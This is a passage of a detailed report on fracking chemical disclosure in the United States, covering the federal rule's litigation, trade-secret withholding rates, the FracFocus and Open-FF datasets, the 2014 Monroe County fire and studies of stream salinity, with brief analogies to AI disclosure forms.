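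Wyoming and Colorado sued at once. *State of California v. Bureau of Land Management* (2020), a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts what followed. A federal judge in Wyoming blocked the rule in September 2015 and struck it down in June 2016, holding that Congress had not given the bureau the authority to issue it. By the time an appeals court took up the case, the Trump administration had replaced Obama's and the bureau was planning to withdraw the rule. The appeals court threw out the Wyoming judgment in 2017 without deciding whether the bureau had the authority. The bureau repealed the rule that December.

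The bureau's stated reasons were that the rule duplicated state and some tribal regulations and burdened the industry with reporting. For chemical disclosure, the duplication argument was stronger in 2017 than a few years earlier because many more states had rules by then, but it did not account for how poorly companies complied with some of them.

California and a coalition of environmental groups challenged the repeal and lost in March 2020. The judge found that the bureau had explained the repeal well enough to clear a "low bar", and declined to decide whether the bureau had the authority to issue the original rule. California appealed. The last entry for the appeal in the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. U.S. Bureau of Land Management* is from August 2021, when the court extended a pause in the case until that November.

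## Trade-secret claims and the 2016 change of form

Without a federal rule, companies in most states kept deciding for themselves which ingredients to withhold. Published figures for how often they did so range from 11% to almost 90%, mainly because some researchers counted ingredients and others counted forms.

Trickey and colleagues downloaded the FracFocus database in January 2019 and analyzed 108,137 forms in the registry's second and third formats. Operators had withheld 18% of the 3.8 million ingredient records, but the paper's totals add up to 95,899 forms with at least one undisclosed ingredient, or 89% of the forms analyzed.

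### Turning one rate into the other

Converting the share of ingredient records withheld into the share of forms with a withheld ingredient requires knowing how the secrets are spread across the forms. Suppose operators file ten forms with 20 ingredients each, and withhold four ingredients on each of nine forms and none on the tenth. They have withheld 36 of the 200 records, or 18%, but 90% of the forms have a gap. If the same 36 secrets were all on two forms, 18 on each, the share of records withheld would still be 18%, but only 20% of the forms would have a gap.

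Trade-secret claims are spread widely across real forms. The forms in Trickey's study averaged about 35 records, of which about six were secret. Underhill and colleagues sorted forms from 2014 to 2022 by the share of records withheld. About 17% had no secrets, 38% had between a tenth and a quarter of their records withheld, 24% had between a quarter and a half withheld, and fewer than 1% had more than half withheld. The remaining 20% or so had some records withheld, but less than a tenth.

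Which rate is more useful depends on the reader. A doctor treating a worker from one well needs that well's form to be complete, while someone estimating national use of a chemical cares more about the share of records that are secret. Trickey and colleagues preferred to count forms because a single entry such as "surfactant mixture" can hide several chemicals, so nobody knows how many chemicals the secret records represent. But this method counts a form that hides one chemical the same as a form that hides dozens.

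The main national studies line up fairly well once the two rates are in separate columns.

| Study | Period | Records withheld | Forms with a withheld ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | January 2011 to February 2013 | 11% | over 70% |
| Secretary of Energy Advisory Board | June to December 2013 | 16% | 84% |
| Konschnik and Dayalu | 2013 to April 2015 | 16.5% | – |
| Trickey and colleagues | 2011 to 2018 | 18% | 89% |
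| Underhill and colleagues | 2014 to 2022 | – | 83% |

EPA reported both of its figures in the same passage, quoted on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' articles. The advisory board's figures are especially easy to confuse because both are 84%. Its task force reported that companies had claimed a trade secret at 84% of wells. In comments on the task force's draft, Halliburton (2014) cited 84% as the average share of chemicals that companies disclosed in full. Both figures are correct and come from the same data.

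The studies also used different definitions, which probably explains part of the gap between 89% and 83%. Trickey and colleagues treated an invalid CAS number as a failure to disclose, while Underhill and colleagues counted only explicit claims of secrecy.

### Did companies become more secretive?

Konschnik and Dayalu found a withholding rate of 16.5%, well above EPA's 11%, and concluded that companies had begun withholding more since 2013. State law required many of the filings by then, and Konschnik told Harvard Law School that they had expected those forms to be "more complete". Withholding rates also appeared unaffected by differences between state laws.

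Part of the increase may come from the second version of the form, which covered chemicals beyond those on workplace safety sheets. Konschnik and colleagues had already found that companies claimed secrecy more often for these extra chemicals, so adding them would raise the overall rate even if no company changed its habits. Their 2013 report also put the undisclosed share at about 20%, far above EPA's figure for roughly the same period, so the starting point for the supposed increase is uncertain.

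Some evidence also suggests that the counts are too high. One company, which the task force did not name, checked its own records for more than 1,500 forms and found that it had claimed secrecy for 400 of almost 58,000 chemicals, or 0.7%. The company could not reproduce that count from the FracFocus database. The task force suspected that people were reading blank CAS fields and zero concentrations as secrecy claims. One company's records can't establish the national rate, but a gap that large supports the task force's call for an audit.

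### What suppliers say they would lose

The industry's main argument is that rivals could use the forms to copy products. A traditional form lists ingredients and their maximum concentrations under each trade name, so a competitor learns what to buy and the most to use, without paying for the research.

Halliburton made this case in its comments to the task force, saying it spent heavily on developing new fluids and would lose its competitive edge without secrecy. It also argued that the public had little at stake, because secret chemicals typically made up 0.1% or less of the fluid, companies usually gave the chemical family, and regulators could get the exact identity when they needed it. It saw no reason to hold fracking companies to a stricter standard than other businesses that claim trade secrets.

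Regulators' power to demand secret ingredients is only partly reassuring. In Colorado, for example, a company had to reveal a secret ingredient if the state's oil and gas director wrote that the information was necessary to respond to a spill or a complaint, which helps only after something has gone wrong. Halliburton also pointed out that several states sampled water before and after fracking without knowing every ingredient. Such sampling can show that the water has changed, but a laboratory may miss a chemical it doesn't know to test for.

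### Secret on one form, named on another

If an ingredient list is a valuable secret, its owner should keep it off every public form. Konschnik and colleagues found seven products whose ingredient lists had appeared on at least one.

One was Halliburton's CLA-Web, an additive that stabilizes clay. One form listed the ingredient as "proprietary", and another listed it as an "ammonium salt" with no CAS number. At least six other forms gave its full chemical name and its CAS number, 51838-31-4.

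TFR-21L, a friction reducer from a supplier called TES, is a weaker example. One form marked the whole product as proprietary, while at least 22 others listed five ingredients, with the CAS number withheld for one, a modified acrylamide polymer. The supplier may have had a real secret in that polymer, but it had less reason to hide the other four ingredients, which included water and ordinary salt.

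SUPERMAX, a surfactant and foaming agent, is a clearer case. At least nine forms listed three ingredients and marked a fourth "proprietary". At least four others listed 22 ingredients with CAS numbers and made no trade-secret claims. If the formula was the same throughout, the one "proprietary" entry stood for 19 chemicals. The withholding rate on the forms with that entry would then be 25% if counted by entries and 86% if counted by chemicals.

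These inconsistencies create a legal problem for the companies, because information on a public form is hard to defend as secret. Konschnik and colleagues considered three explanations: the company released the secret after it lost its value, a state rejected the claim, or someone published the information by accident. They argued that in each case the company could no longer claim secrecy for the same product elsewhere.

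Careless filing could be another explanation. Four forms for the product CL-350HT listed 10, 3, 5 and 16 ingredients, so some operators may have copied the wrong list or used a different version of the formula. Suppliers decide what is secret, but operators file the forms, and Underhill and colleagues note that operators often don't fully know what they are reporting. The seven products show that nobody was comparing claims across forms. But they came from a slow search for inconsistencies rather than a random sample, so they can't establish what share of all claims was unjustified.

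### One list for the additives, another for the chemicals

Under the systems approach, an operator lists the additives in one place and all the ingredients in another, without showing which ingredients belong to which additive. This was supposed to tell the public what chemicals were used without revealing the recipes to competitors.

A traditional form shows that HAI-404M, the Halliburton corrosion inhibitor, contains methanol, isopropanol and 1-(benzyl)quinolinium chloride. A systems form shows that the crew used HAI-404M, but it lists these three chemicals together with the ingredients of every other additive that went down the well. A competitor can't tell from the form which product contained the methanol, or whether several did.

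The task force thought this would generally protect trade secrets well enough that there would be few, if any, exemptions. But Halliburton, which already used a form of the systems approach, said competitors could still work out a product's contents unless the supplier withheld certain key ingredients. That is plausible for an unusual compound. A chemist who sees an unfamiliar quinolinium salt in the combined list may guess that it came from the corrosion inhibitor.

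From October 1, 2014, one of Halliburton's main competitors, Baker Hughes (2014), instead disclosed a single list of all the chemicals in its products for each fracturing job, with maximum concentrations. It said the policy still protected the proprietary information that its growth depended on. The Associated Press (2014) reported that the company would no longer withhold anything on trade-secret grounds. The policy is strong evidence against the claim that no service company could compete without secret ingredients. It doesn't prove that Halliburton could have done the same without hurting its business, since the two companies sold different products.

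Under the systems format, the public can no longer tell which supplier's product contained a chemical or what the chemical was for. Underhill and colleagues therefore had to leave systems forms out of their ranking of suppliers. Konschnik and Dayalu supported the format but wanted states to keep the power to request an individual product's ingredient list.

In an encouraging early result, Konschnik and Dayalu found that withholding rates were about a quarter as high on systems forms as on traditional ones. An EPA spokeswoman told Inside Climate News in 2015 that the systems approach "should reduce the number of trade secret claims". In April 2016 FracFocus made the systems form the default in the third version of the registry, although operators could still choose the traditional form.

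### What happened after it became the default

Trickey and colleagues used the switch to test the idea. This table gives the share of forms with at least one withheld ingredient.

| Period | Systems approach | Traditional |
|---|---|---|
| Second version of the form, until 2016 | 56% of 1,036 forms | 91% of 72,863 |
| July to September 2016 | 76% of 1,262 | 93% of 1,304 |
| October to December 2018 | 88% of 1,025 | 85% of 1,004 |

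The early gap was misleading because the operators who used the new format had made a special effort to do so. Only 1.4% of forms in the second version used it. A company that had already decided to disclose everything, as Baker Hughes had, would prefer a layout that hid its recipes, so the low rate of trade-secret claims could reflect those companies' intentions more than any effect of the layout. Once the systems approach was the default, operators who wanted to keep secrets used it too, and wrote "proprietary" in the combined list. Anyone who judges a new template for AI disclosures by the first developers to adopt it could make the same mistake.

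The apparent reversal at the end of 2018 deserves less weight than it has received. The researchers downloaded their data on January 15, 2019, when operators in many states still had weeks left to report December jobs. The final quarter had only 13% of that year's systems forms, so its data were probably incomplete. The figure for the whole of 2018, 87% of 8,016 systems forms, is more reliable and still shows that most of the early advantage had gone.

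The best evidence that the format helped comes from following the same operators over time. The share of forms with a secret fell from 92% to 78% among 33 operators who switched to the format completely, and from 98% to 95% among 50 who never used it. The first drop is about 11 percentage points larger, although operators who switched may have been planning to disclose more anyway. The third version also warned users about invalid CAS numbers, which the study counted as withheld, so the warnings may explain some of the drop in both groups.

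A count of forms would also miss partial improvement. If an operator used to hide six ingredients and now hides one, the form still counts as withholding. Underhill's data suggest that something like this happened. The number of secret records, excluding proppants, fell from 149,141 in 2014 to 43,595 in 2022, or from 5.4 to 3.4 per fracturing job. Some of the later records may cover more chemicals than before, so the decline doesn't prove that disclosure improved, but it is a reason not to conclude that the format had no effect.

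The systems approach does not ensure full disclosure on its own. Every third-version form from Virginia and California used it, yet 49% of Virginia's 281 forms had at least one withheld ingredient, while none of California's 370 did. California requires companies to report every chemical and its CAS number to the state even if they claim a trade secret, and the state's public website lists additives separately from ingredients. This layout may make such a rule easier for suppliers to accept, but companies disclosed every ingredient where the law required it.

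### More forms with secrets, and many more pounds

Underhill and colleagues extended the record to the end of 2022. The share of forms with at least one explicit secrecy claim rose from 79.3% in 2014 to 87.5% in 2022. Over the whole period, the share was 92% in Utah, 86% in Texas and 47% in Kansas.

The paper also reported the total weight of the secret ingredients. It fell from 728 million pounds in 2014 to 385 million in 2016, then rose to 2.96 billion in 2022, about four times the 2014 total.

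The paper calls this a 43.7% average yearly increase, which readers could easily mistake for compound growth. The total rose from 728 million pounds to 2.96 billion in eight years, a compound rate of about 19% a year. Compound growth of 43.7% a year would have multiplied the total by about 18 over the same period.

Much of the increase came from larger jobs. The median job grew from about 25 million pounds of fluid to 156 million, while the number of jobs fell by more than half. Multiplying the median by the number of jobs gives a rough national total, which nearly tripled. On that estimate, secret ingredients rose from about 0.10% of all the fluid to 0.15%, so their share grew by about half rather than fourfold. These estimates are close to Halliburton's figure of 0.1%, though medians are an unreliable basis for national totals.

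Proppants made up three quarters of the total secret weight in 2022. The secret records for everything else averaged 16,499 pounds each and totaled about 719 million pounds. Suppliers have moved from plain sand to ceramics and grains with patented or secret coatings, and have increasingly claimed that these are proprietary. The total secret weight of ingredients other than proppants showed no statistically significant change over the period.

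A secret proppant isn't necessarily harmless, since some resin coatings can be toxic. But the fourfold increase doesn't mean companies pumped four times as much secret biocide or corrosion inhibitor into the ground. The split is approximate because the researchers had to identify proppants from the names operators typed in.

### Making companies defend their claims

After the form changed, the company still decided what was secret. Konschnik and colleagues compared two federal laws to see what happens when someone else can question that decision.

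The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act requires facilities to report hazardous chemicals. A company that wants to withhold a chemical's identity as a trade secret must substantiate the claim when it files it. Anyone may challenge the claim, and EPA must then resolve the dispute within nine months. Fewer than 1% of facilities have made a trade-secret claim.

The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which covers industrial chemicals more generally, long had no general requirement that companies substantiate secrecy claims and no process for the public to challenge them. A 1992 report for EPA found such claims in more than 25% of companies' notices of substantial risk and in about half of their records of significant hazardous reactions. EPA could challenge claims itself but rarely did. As of 2005, it was challenging about 14 a year in health and safety studies, out of thousands.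 Companies withdrew almost all of the claims it challenged, which suggests that at least some had little basis.

The contrast is striking, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The 1% is a share of facilities, each of which may file many documents, while the 25% is a share of notices. The laws also cover different information. A plant storing a well-known hazardous chemical often has no secret to protect, while a company reporting a new compound may have one.

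Fracking rules offer a more direct comparison, with mixed results. Colorado required companies to justify their trade-secret claims to the state and let people "directly and adversely affected" by a violation challenge those claims. Even so, 89% of Colorado's forms from 2014 to 2022 had a secret ingredient. Arkansas had adopted the emergency-planning law's procedures in its fracking rule by 2013, and its rate was 58%, lower than in most states but far above 1%. Requiring a written justification seems to do little to limit secrecy claims unless an official is likely to read it and willing to reject it.

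Konschnik and colleagues recommended that states copy the emergency-planning law's procedures and consider penalties for claiming trade secrecy for a product that is fully disclosed on another form. The task force also wanted standards for claims and a way to challenge them. Underhill and colleagues would go further and presume that a chemical's identity is not a trade secret unless the company proves otherwise. Halliburton objected to any special standard for fracking and said it already gave robust justifications in the states that required them.

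Congress has since tightened the weaker federal law. Amendments passed in June 2016 limited many new TSCA secrecy claims to ten years, so the first were due to expire on June 22, 2026. EPA's *TSCA CBI Claim Expiration and Extension Requests* (2026) explains how to extend a claim for confidential business information (CBI). A company that wants another ten years must apply at least 30 days before the claim expires. It must also justify the request, but for information other than a chemical's identity, it can ask EPA to rely on the original justification. EPA reviews every extension request, but it may initially review only a sample of new claims.

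The time limit deals with a problem that Konschnik and colleagues had identified: some secrets lose their value as they age. An expiring claim makes the company decide whether secrecy is still worth the paperwork, whereas a permanent one leaves the public to find out which secrets are obsolete and challenge them. EPA (2026) warned in April that if a company does nothing, the agency may publish the information without further notice. The warning came with the first public list of expiring claims, 29 days before the deadline for the earliest ones. If EPA misses its own deadline for giving notice or reviewing a request, the information stays secret until it does so.

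## From single PDFs to a searchable dataset, and who used it

In 2012, anyone who wanted to study fracking chemicals across many wells had to open FracFocus forms one PDF at a time. SkyTruth's David Manthos told WHYY that the registry held forms for more than 30,000 wells, and that copying every ingredient into a spreadsheet by hand would have taken about six years and cost $90,000 at minimum wage. That is roughly 25 minutes per form.

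Paul Woods, who handled SkyTruth's large datasets, spent about three months writing a bot that collected the available PDFs every night and compiled their contents into a database. SkyTruth (2012) released the database for free that November, with data from more than 27,000 forms. The group left the errors in so that other people could measure and fix them. Its map showed a few wells in the middle of the ocean because operators had typed the wrong coordinates.

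The copying soon stopped when FracFocus changed its website, leaving SkyTruth with nothing newer than May 2013, according to the download page for SkyTruth's *fracking chemical database*. Gary Allison of Ohio State University, who later built a cleaned version of the registry called Open-FF, wrote in the blog post *Dealing with changes in open-source packages* that FracFocus had locked out SkyTruth and others to keep them from overloading its servers. *An Environmental FOIA*, a note in the California Law Review, points out that the site's terms of use also restricted "public use, sharing, and aggregation of the data". It was fair to block bots that overloaded the servers, but FracFocus could have solved that problem by offering all the data as one file, which it didn't do for two more years.

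Allison later used SkyTruth's copy in a way the group hadn't planned. He checked it against the live registry, running about four searches a minute to avoid overloading the servers, and found that 140 forms had disappeared from the registry. He suspected simple mistakes but couldn't be sure.

### The bulk download

On May 7, 2015, FracFocus began offering its raw data as a download. In the Environmental Defense Fund's *FracFocus Enters the Era of Big Data* (2015), EDF attorney Adam Peltz welcomed the change as the registry's most important response so far to the Energy Department task force. By then the registry covered nearly 100,000 wells. Peltz estimated that companies were reporting about 95% of fracturing jobs, up from about half in 2011, but gave no source for the 95% figure.

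The download omits the chemical records from forms that FracFocus released through May 2013, although the PDFs are still on the site. Anyone who wants a table of ingredients from the registry's first two years has to extract them from the PDFs again or use SkyTruth's copy, as Allison did.

It was also hard to use. Open-FF (2026) describes it as "NOT a database", because hundreds of companies filled in the forms differently and often carelessly. By May 2026 it held more than 6 million chemical records from over 200,000 forms.

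### What Open-FF does to a record

Allison began developing Open-FF in 2018. If an operator typed "Hallibrton" as the supplier, "Methyl Alchol" as the ingredient and 67-56-1 as the CAS number, a search for "Halliburton" and "methanol" would miss the record.

Open-FF first compares the name and the number with two reference databases, one from the Chemical Abstracts Service and one from EPA. In this case the number belongs to methanol and the name is close enough, so Open-FF labels the record as methanol. When the name and number conflict, Open-FF assigns its best guess if there is enough evidence for one. If the operator entered "proprietary" in place of the number, Open-FF labels the record a trade secret and doesn't try to identify the chemical.

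Operators have entered the name of one supplier, Halliburton, in more than 80 ways, including "Halluburton", "Halliberton" and "HES". Open-FF uses hand-checked translation tables to give them all the value "halliburton" in a new column. It also flags duplicates and other questionable entries, which users can filter out.

The last step is to calculate the mass of each ingredient, which the PDF forms don't give. For example, a form might report 10 million gallons of water, with water making up 83.4% of the fluid by mass and methanol 0.005%.

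1. Water weighs about 8.34 pounds a gallon, so the water weighs 83.4 million pounds.
2. That is 83.4% of the fluid, so the whole job weighs 83.4 million ÷ 0.834, or 100 million pounds.
3. Methanol is 0.005% of that, or 5,000 pounds.

Open-FF treats the calculated mass as a maximum, because operators usually report the top of the range on a supplier's safety sheet. About half of the records in the bulk data now include a mass, which Open-FF uses to check its calculations. The method also works for a secret ingredient if the operator gave its percentage, so Underhill and colleagues could add up billions of pounds of chemicals without knowing what they were.

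The calculated ingredient masses depend on the accuracy of the numbers operators entered. If someone adds an extra zero to the water volume, all those masses on the form become ten times too large. Underhill and colleagues dropped one record with a calculated mass about a hundred times that of any other. Its form reported ten times the usual water volume for that area and period.

Cleaning cannot fix some faults in the data. Thousands of records have blank or dummy CAS numbers, such as 0000-00-0. Of these, 4,428 entries totaling 152 billion pounds are probably water, but the forms do not show whether it was fresh water or recycled wastewater, which can contain benzene. A chemical's stated purpose can also mislead, because operators report the purpose of the whole additive. A solvent in a corrosion inhibitor, for example, may be listed as a corrosion inhibitor itself.

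### Who paid to make it usable

The Colcom Foundation, the WestWind Foundation and the clothing company Patagonia supported SkyTruth's work. EPA built its own database from the PDFs at public expense. The FracTracker Alliance, a nonprofit that maps oil and gas development, has sponsored Open-FF since 2023. A grant from the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, a federal agency, paid for part of Underhill's study of trade secrets.

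Companies that could afford it could buy a cleaned version of the data. A leaflet for Oseberg's *oseFrac* advertises 641,289 corrections to CAS numbers in a dataset of 4 million rows, or about one row in six if each correction was to a different row. Oseberg has an interest in making the raw data look bad, but the figure is plausible given how many invalid CAS numbers EPA found in the early forms.

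So several teams separately repaired much the same data, and foundations, taxpayers and customers paid for it. Operators and FracFocus could have prevented many of the errors much more cheaply when the forms were filed. Most of the 80 spellings of Halliburton probably came in after the second version of the form added drop-down menus and error messages, because the chemical records in the bulk file begin around the time that version became compulsory. A list of approved supplier names would have prevented them. Regulators who design AI disclosure forms could avoid similar errors by giving each developer and model a fixed identifier from the start.

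### What EPA could and couldn't learn

EPA was the most prominent early user. Congress had urged the agency to study whether fracking affects drinking water, and EPA built a database from the early forms. The final assessment, *Hydraulic Fracturing for Oil and Gas* (2016), drew on that database.

Some of the most useful results concerned water rather than chemicals. EPA added up the water volumes operators reported for 2011 and 2012 and compared them with total water use in 401 counties. Fracking generally accounted for less than 1% of water use, but it accounted for at least 10% in 26 counties and at least half in four. In 17 Texas counties, the reported volume exceeded EPA's estimate of the fresh water readily available each year. EPA cautioned that this didn't prove those counties had suffered shortages. The true volumes were probably higher than reported where many operators had not yet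 joined the registry.

EPA called its database an "incomplete picture" because of the gaps and errors in those forms. The agency found cases in which fracking activities had affected drinking water, but it couldn't estimate how common they were nationally. In its 2015 draft, EPA had reported no evidence of "widespread, systemic impacts". According to its question-and-answer page, EPA removed that sentence after comments from its Science Advisory Board because the data could not support it quantitatively.

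Better forms would have solved only part of this, because even a perfect list of what went down a well can't show what reached the groundwater. EPA also lacked local measurements of water quality from before and after fracking. It had hoped to collect some by monitoring a site from before the first fracking job, but never found one that met both its scientific requirements and its potential partners' business needs.

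### Health researchers and campaigners

Toxicologists used EPA's database to decide which chemicals to examine. *Critical evaluation of human health risks due to hydraulic fracturing* used the European Union's hazard rules to classify the compounds present in at least 20% of the fluids. Propargyl alcohol, often used in corrosion inhibitors, is toxic if swallowed or inhaled and burns the skin. The solvent 2-butoxyethanol falls into a milder category. The toxicologists warned that such a ranking measures hazard, the harm a chemical can do, and that estimating risk also requires knowing how people might be exposed.

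Another team cleaned the registry's data to build *WellExplorer*, which links 3.3 million ingredient entries from 134,900 wells to information about toxicity and effects on hormones. A resident can use it to look up the chemicals reported in a place and their possible effects.

Most studies that rank fracking chemicals compile a list of disclosed chemicals and look each one up in toxicity databases, according to *Review of the environmental and health risks of hydraulic fracturing fluids*. This is sensible, but it leaves out secret ingredients and gives no score to chemicals that nobody has tested, so a chemical's absence from a ranking is less reassuring than a low place in it.

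In an earlier paper, Underhill and colleagues used the data to count chemicals that the Safe Drinking Water Act would regulate if Congress had not exempted most fracking. They also noticed a jump in benzene on a group of Texas forms from 2019. They suspected that the operators were reusing wastewater and had listed its contents, even though the rules don't require them to do so. If so, other operators may have pumped benzene in reused wastewater without reporting it.

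Physicians for Social Responsibility, a campaign group, searched the data for PFAS, a family of long-lasting toxic compounds. Such a search can find reported uses of PFAS but can't rule out others, because a chemical listed only as, say, "proprietary surfactant" could be a PFAS. Campaigners also used the data to check companies' filings in Colorado.

Allison was less impressed by how states used it. In Open-FF's *Connecting a huge PDF library with a bulk download*, he wrote that the few state employees he had dealt with gave him the impression that they "don't use the data for much of anything" beyond confirming that a form exists. Activists and public health advocates seemed to him overwhelmed by the data's complexity. His contacts were limited, and at least one regulator in Dundon's survey used the registry twice a week to find violations. But checking whether a company has filed requires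 much less of the data than studying what it pumped.

### The fire in Monroe County

On the morning of June 28, 2014, a fire broke out on a well pad in Monroe County, Ohio, apparently after a broken hydraulic line sprayed fluid onto hot equipment. Statoil, a Norwegian oil company, owned the pad, and Halliburton was working there. EPA's on-scene coordinator kept a daily log of the response. *Statoil Eisenbarth Well Response* (Justice, 2014) reports at least 16 products on the pad. One was GasPerm 1000, an additive containing isopropanol, citrus extract and "proprietary components". The fire involved about 7,000 gallons of it.

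Firefighting water washed chemicals into a stream that leads to the Ohio River, 1.7 miles above a public water intake. State wildlife officials estimated that 70,000 fish died along about five miles of the stream. EPA and its Ohio counterpart began sampling the water without knowing everything that might be in it. Halliburton gave them the secret ingredients of GasPerm 1000 on July 3, five days after the fire.

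Mother Jones' *Halliburton Fracking Spill Mystery* (2014) reports that Halliburton gave the information to firefighters and the head of the state's oil and gas division sooner, within two days, but that Ohio law barred them from sharing it even with environmental agencies. Halliburton said it would have told EPA earlier if EPA had asked, but Ohio EPA said a representative of the responding agencies had asked for a complete list just after the spill.

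*An Environmental FOIA* gives a different account, in which firefighters received a list that left out the secret ingredients. Justice's log confirms when the environmental agencies got them but doesn't establish what the firefighters knew.

The delay may have done little damage to the testing. Once EPA had the ingredients, it concluded that its existing methods would be adequate if the laboratory also reported compounds it could identify only tentatively. But nobody on the sampling team could have known that beforehand. Local water authorities and residents still didn't have the full list when Mother Jones published its story that July.

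FracFocus was of little use in this emergency. Ohio gave operators 60 days after a job to file, and they could leave trade secrets off the form. Officials might have found more of GasPerm 1000's ingredients on older forms from other wells, but the bulk download was still ten months away, and those forms might have said "proprietary" too. Responders need a complete list that they can get immediately and share with one another, even if the public version omits some ingredients.

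### Chemicals with names but no safe dose

Responders in Ohio knew that an additive called BE-9 contained tributyl tetradecyl phosphonium chloride, but no approved standard method existed for detecting the chemical. EPA obtained an industry method with the help of a federal health agency and shared it with Statoil's consultant so that a laboratory could develop a test.

Toxicity data are even scarcer. EPA's final assessment considered 1,606 chemicals found in fracking fluid or wastewater. Only 173 (11%) had a toxicity value that a health assessor could use to judge the risk of swallowing small amounts over a long period. More than nine in ten chemicals in the fluid lacked such a value, a larger share than in the wastewater. *Salting the Earth* reports an analysis that found enough data for 62% of 134 chemicals detected in wastewater.

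These percentages give a rarely used compound the same weight as methanol, so they don't show what share of the fluid by mass is untested. Coverage is somewhat better under a looser standard: EPA found at least some relevant public data for 735 of the 1,606 chemicals, though some of those data had undergone little or no peer review. The agency noted that chemicals in other industries often have similar gaps. Full disclosure by every operator would not have filled the gaps for fracking chemicals, because the studies didn't exist.

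Open-FF could, however, help researchers decide which studies to do first. Nicole Deziel, an environmental health researcher, told *Salting the Earth* that one of the biggest obstacles was the lack of a complete list ranked by priority: "We don't know which pollutants have the highest probability of exposure or health impact." Open-FF can supply part of that ranking by showing how often companies report a chemical and how many pounds they use. Ethylene glycol, for example, appears in about 40% of fracking jobs.

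## What changed after disclosure became mandatory

*Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) examines whether the state disclosure rules changed what companies did, using evidence from rivers and streams. It combines records of 154,324 fracked wells in 16 states with 325,351 water readings from 2006 to 2019.

They studied the salts bromide, chloride, barium and strontium rather than the chemicals on the forms. Water trapped in deep rock contains high concentrations of all four, and a fracked well brings that water to the surface as waste. The salts do not biodegrade, and public agencies were measuring them before the rules existed. Testing a stream for them can therefore reveal a wastewater spill even if nobody knows what the crew pumped underground.

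### Comparing neighboring watersheds

A watershed is an area of land that drains to a common outlet, about 230 square miles on average. The researchers compared watersheds that had fracking before their state's rule with nearby ones that never did. Suppose chloride falls by 6% after the rule in a watershed with fracking but rises by 4% in a neighboring one without it. Chloride would probably have risen by 4% in the first watershed too without the rule, so the rule's estimated effect is a fall of about 10%.

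The actual calculation compares each monitoring station with its own past and adjusts for rain and temperature. It also uses the fact that states adopted the rule at different times, from August 2010 in Wyoming to March 2015 in Kentucky. A nationwide change in technology would have reached every state at about the same time. The method assumes that salt levels in the two kinds of watershed would have moved in parallel without the rule, and they showed no sign of diverging before it took effect.

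Bonetti and colleagues ran the comparison both across each state and within sub-basins, which are small groups of adjoining watersheds. Converted to percentages, their estimates are:

| Salt | Change, same state | Change, same sub-basin |
|---|---|---|
| Chloride | −18% | −11% |
| Barium | −9% | −6% |
| Strontium | −4% | −4% (not significant) |
| Bromide | −10% (not significant) | +5% (not significant) |
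| All four together | −14% | −9% |

Bromide had the fewest readings, which may explain its erratic results. The fall in the other salts began in the first year after a rule took effect, deepened in the second and then held steady.

Some of the comparison watersheds lie downstream of fracking, so cleaner practices upstream would have improved their water too and hidden part of the effect. When the researchers kept only comparison watersheds on higher ground, the overall fall grew to roughly 17%. *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2023), another version of the paper, gives the range as 9 to 17%, probably for this reason.

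The paper estimates that chloride fell by about 7.9 milligrams per liter and calls this ecologically meaningful. A few very salty stations inflate that average. The median reading in watersheds with fracking was 15 milligrams per liter, and a 17% fall from that level is about 2.5. Earlier work by the same researchers found that fracking raised salt levels in streams but left them well below toxic limits.

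### Spikes and spills

That earlier work also found that salt levels jump between 91 and 180 days after drilling starts, when a new well begins to produce large amounts of wastewater. Bonetti and colleagues found that this jump was 22% smaller after the rules at stations within 15 kilometers of a well and probably downstream of it. A general trend toward cleaner rivers would not explain an improvement tied to this particular stage in the life of a well.

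The 22% figure is hard to reconcile with the overall result, though. If each well's total salt contribution had fallen by 22%, fracking would have had to supply about 40% of the salt in these streams for the total to fall by 9%. That seems high for watersheds of this size. Either wells improved by more than 22% at other stages, or something else caused part of the 9% fall.

Spills appear to have declined as well. In Colorado, New Mexico, North Dakota and Pennsylvania, the chance that a watershed had at least one fracking-related incident in a given month fell by about 6 percentage points. But this evidence is much weaker than the water results. All four states' rules took effect between February 15 and April 16, 2012, and the calculation removes any change the states shared in a given month, so the result depends heavily on a few weeks when only some of them had a rule. The estimated drop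 of 6 percentage points in wastewater incidents is also suspiciously large, because the average monthly chance of one over the whole period was only 4.5%.

Companies also drilled new wells at a rate almost 7% lower, according to *How disclosure mandates can make fracking greener* (2024), a summary from IESE, Bonetti's business school. The researchers attribute more than 90% of the improvement in water quality to companies operating each well more cleanly rather than to fewer wells. They found no significant change in how much oil and gas the wells produced.

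Cleaner operation can be expensive. The paper cites International Energy Agency estimates of $800,000 per well for better well construction and $1.6 million for proper wastewater handling, and calls these costs "significant but manageable". Together they add 20% to the cost of a $12 million well and 60% to the cost of a $4 million well. The water data can't show which of these steps companies took, and some companies may simply have been more careful.

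### Checks where nothing should have happened

If the rules caused the improvement, they should not have affected pollution that has little to do with fracking. Bonetti and colleagues repeated the analysis for dissolved oxygen, fecal bacteria and phosphorus, which farming and housing also affect. They found no consistent pattern, and only one of eight estimates was statistically significant.

They also looked at watersheds that had only conventional wells, which the disclosure rules didn't cover, and again found no significant change. This check is only partly reassuring, because the within-sub-basin estimate was a fall of about 5.5%, and it was uncertain enough to be consistent with either no change or the 9% fall in watersheds with fracking.

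Other new rules are a bigger worry, because states were also tightening standards for wastewater pits and well construction. Five of the 16 states (Ohio, Pennsylvania, Montana, North Dakota and Utah) adopted disclosure along with other changes, and those five supplied 58% of the water readings. In Pennsylvania, new rules on well construction and the location of wastewater pits took effect on the same day as the disclosure rule.

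The researchers adjusted for this by counting the other rules in force at each date, and the results barely changed. But a count is crude, because it gives a minor amendment the same weight as a ban on discharging wastewater, and it can't separate two rules that began on the same day in the same state. The evidence from other states is more helpful. When the researchers estimated the effect for each state and weighted the states equally, the average fall was slightly larger, so Pennsylvania and Ohio don't seem to drive the result alone.

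The study has hundreds of thousands of readings but covers only 16 states, each of which adopted its rule once, so the data may also contain few independent tests. When Bonetti and colleagues calculated the uncertainty state by state, the overall estimates stayed the same but were significant only at the 10% level. Water quality probably did improve, but the size of the improvement and how much of it was due to disclosure are less certain than the headline range suggests.

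### How publicity could reduce pollution

Bonetti and colleagues argue that the disclosure rules, which didn't require anyone to spill less, worked through public pressure. In their account, the forms gave reporters, neighbors and campaigners information to use against companies, which made accidents more damaging to the companies.

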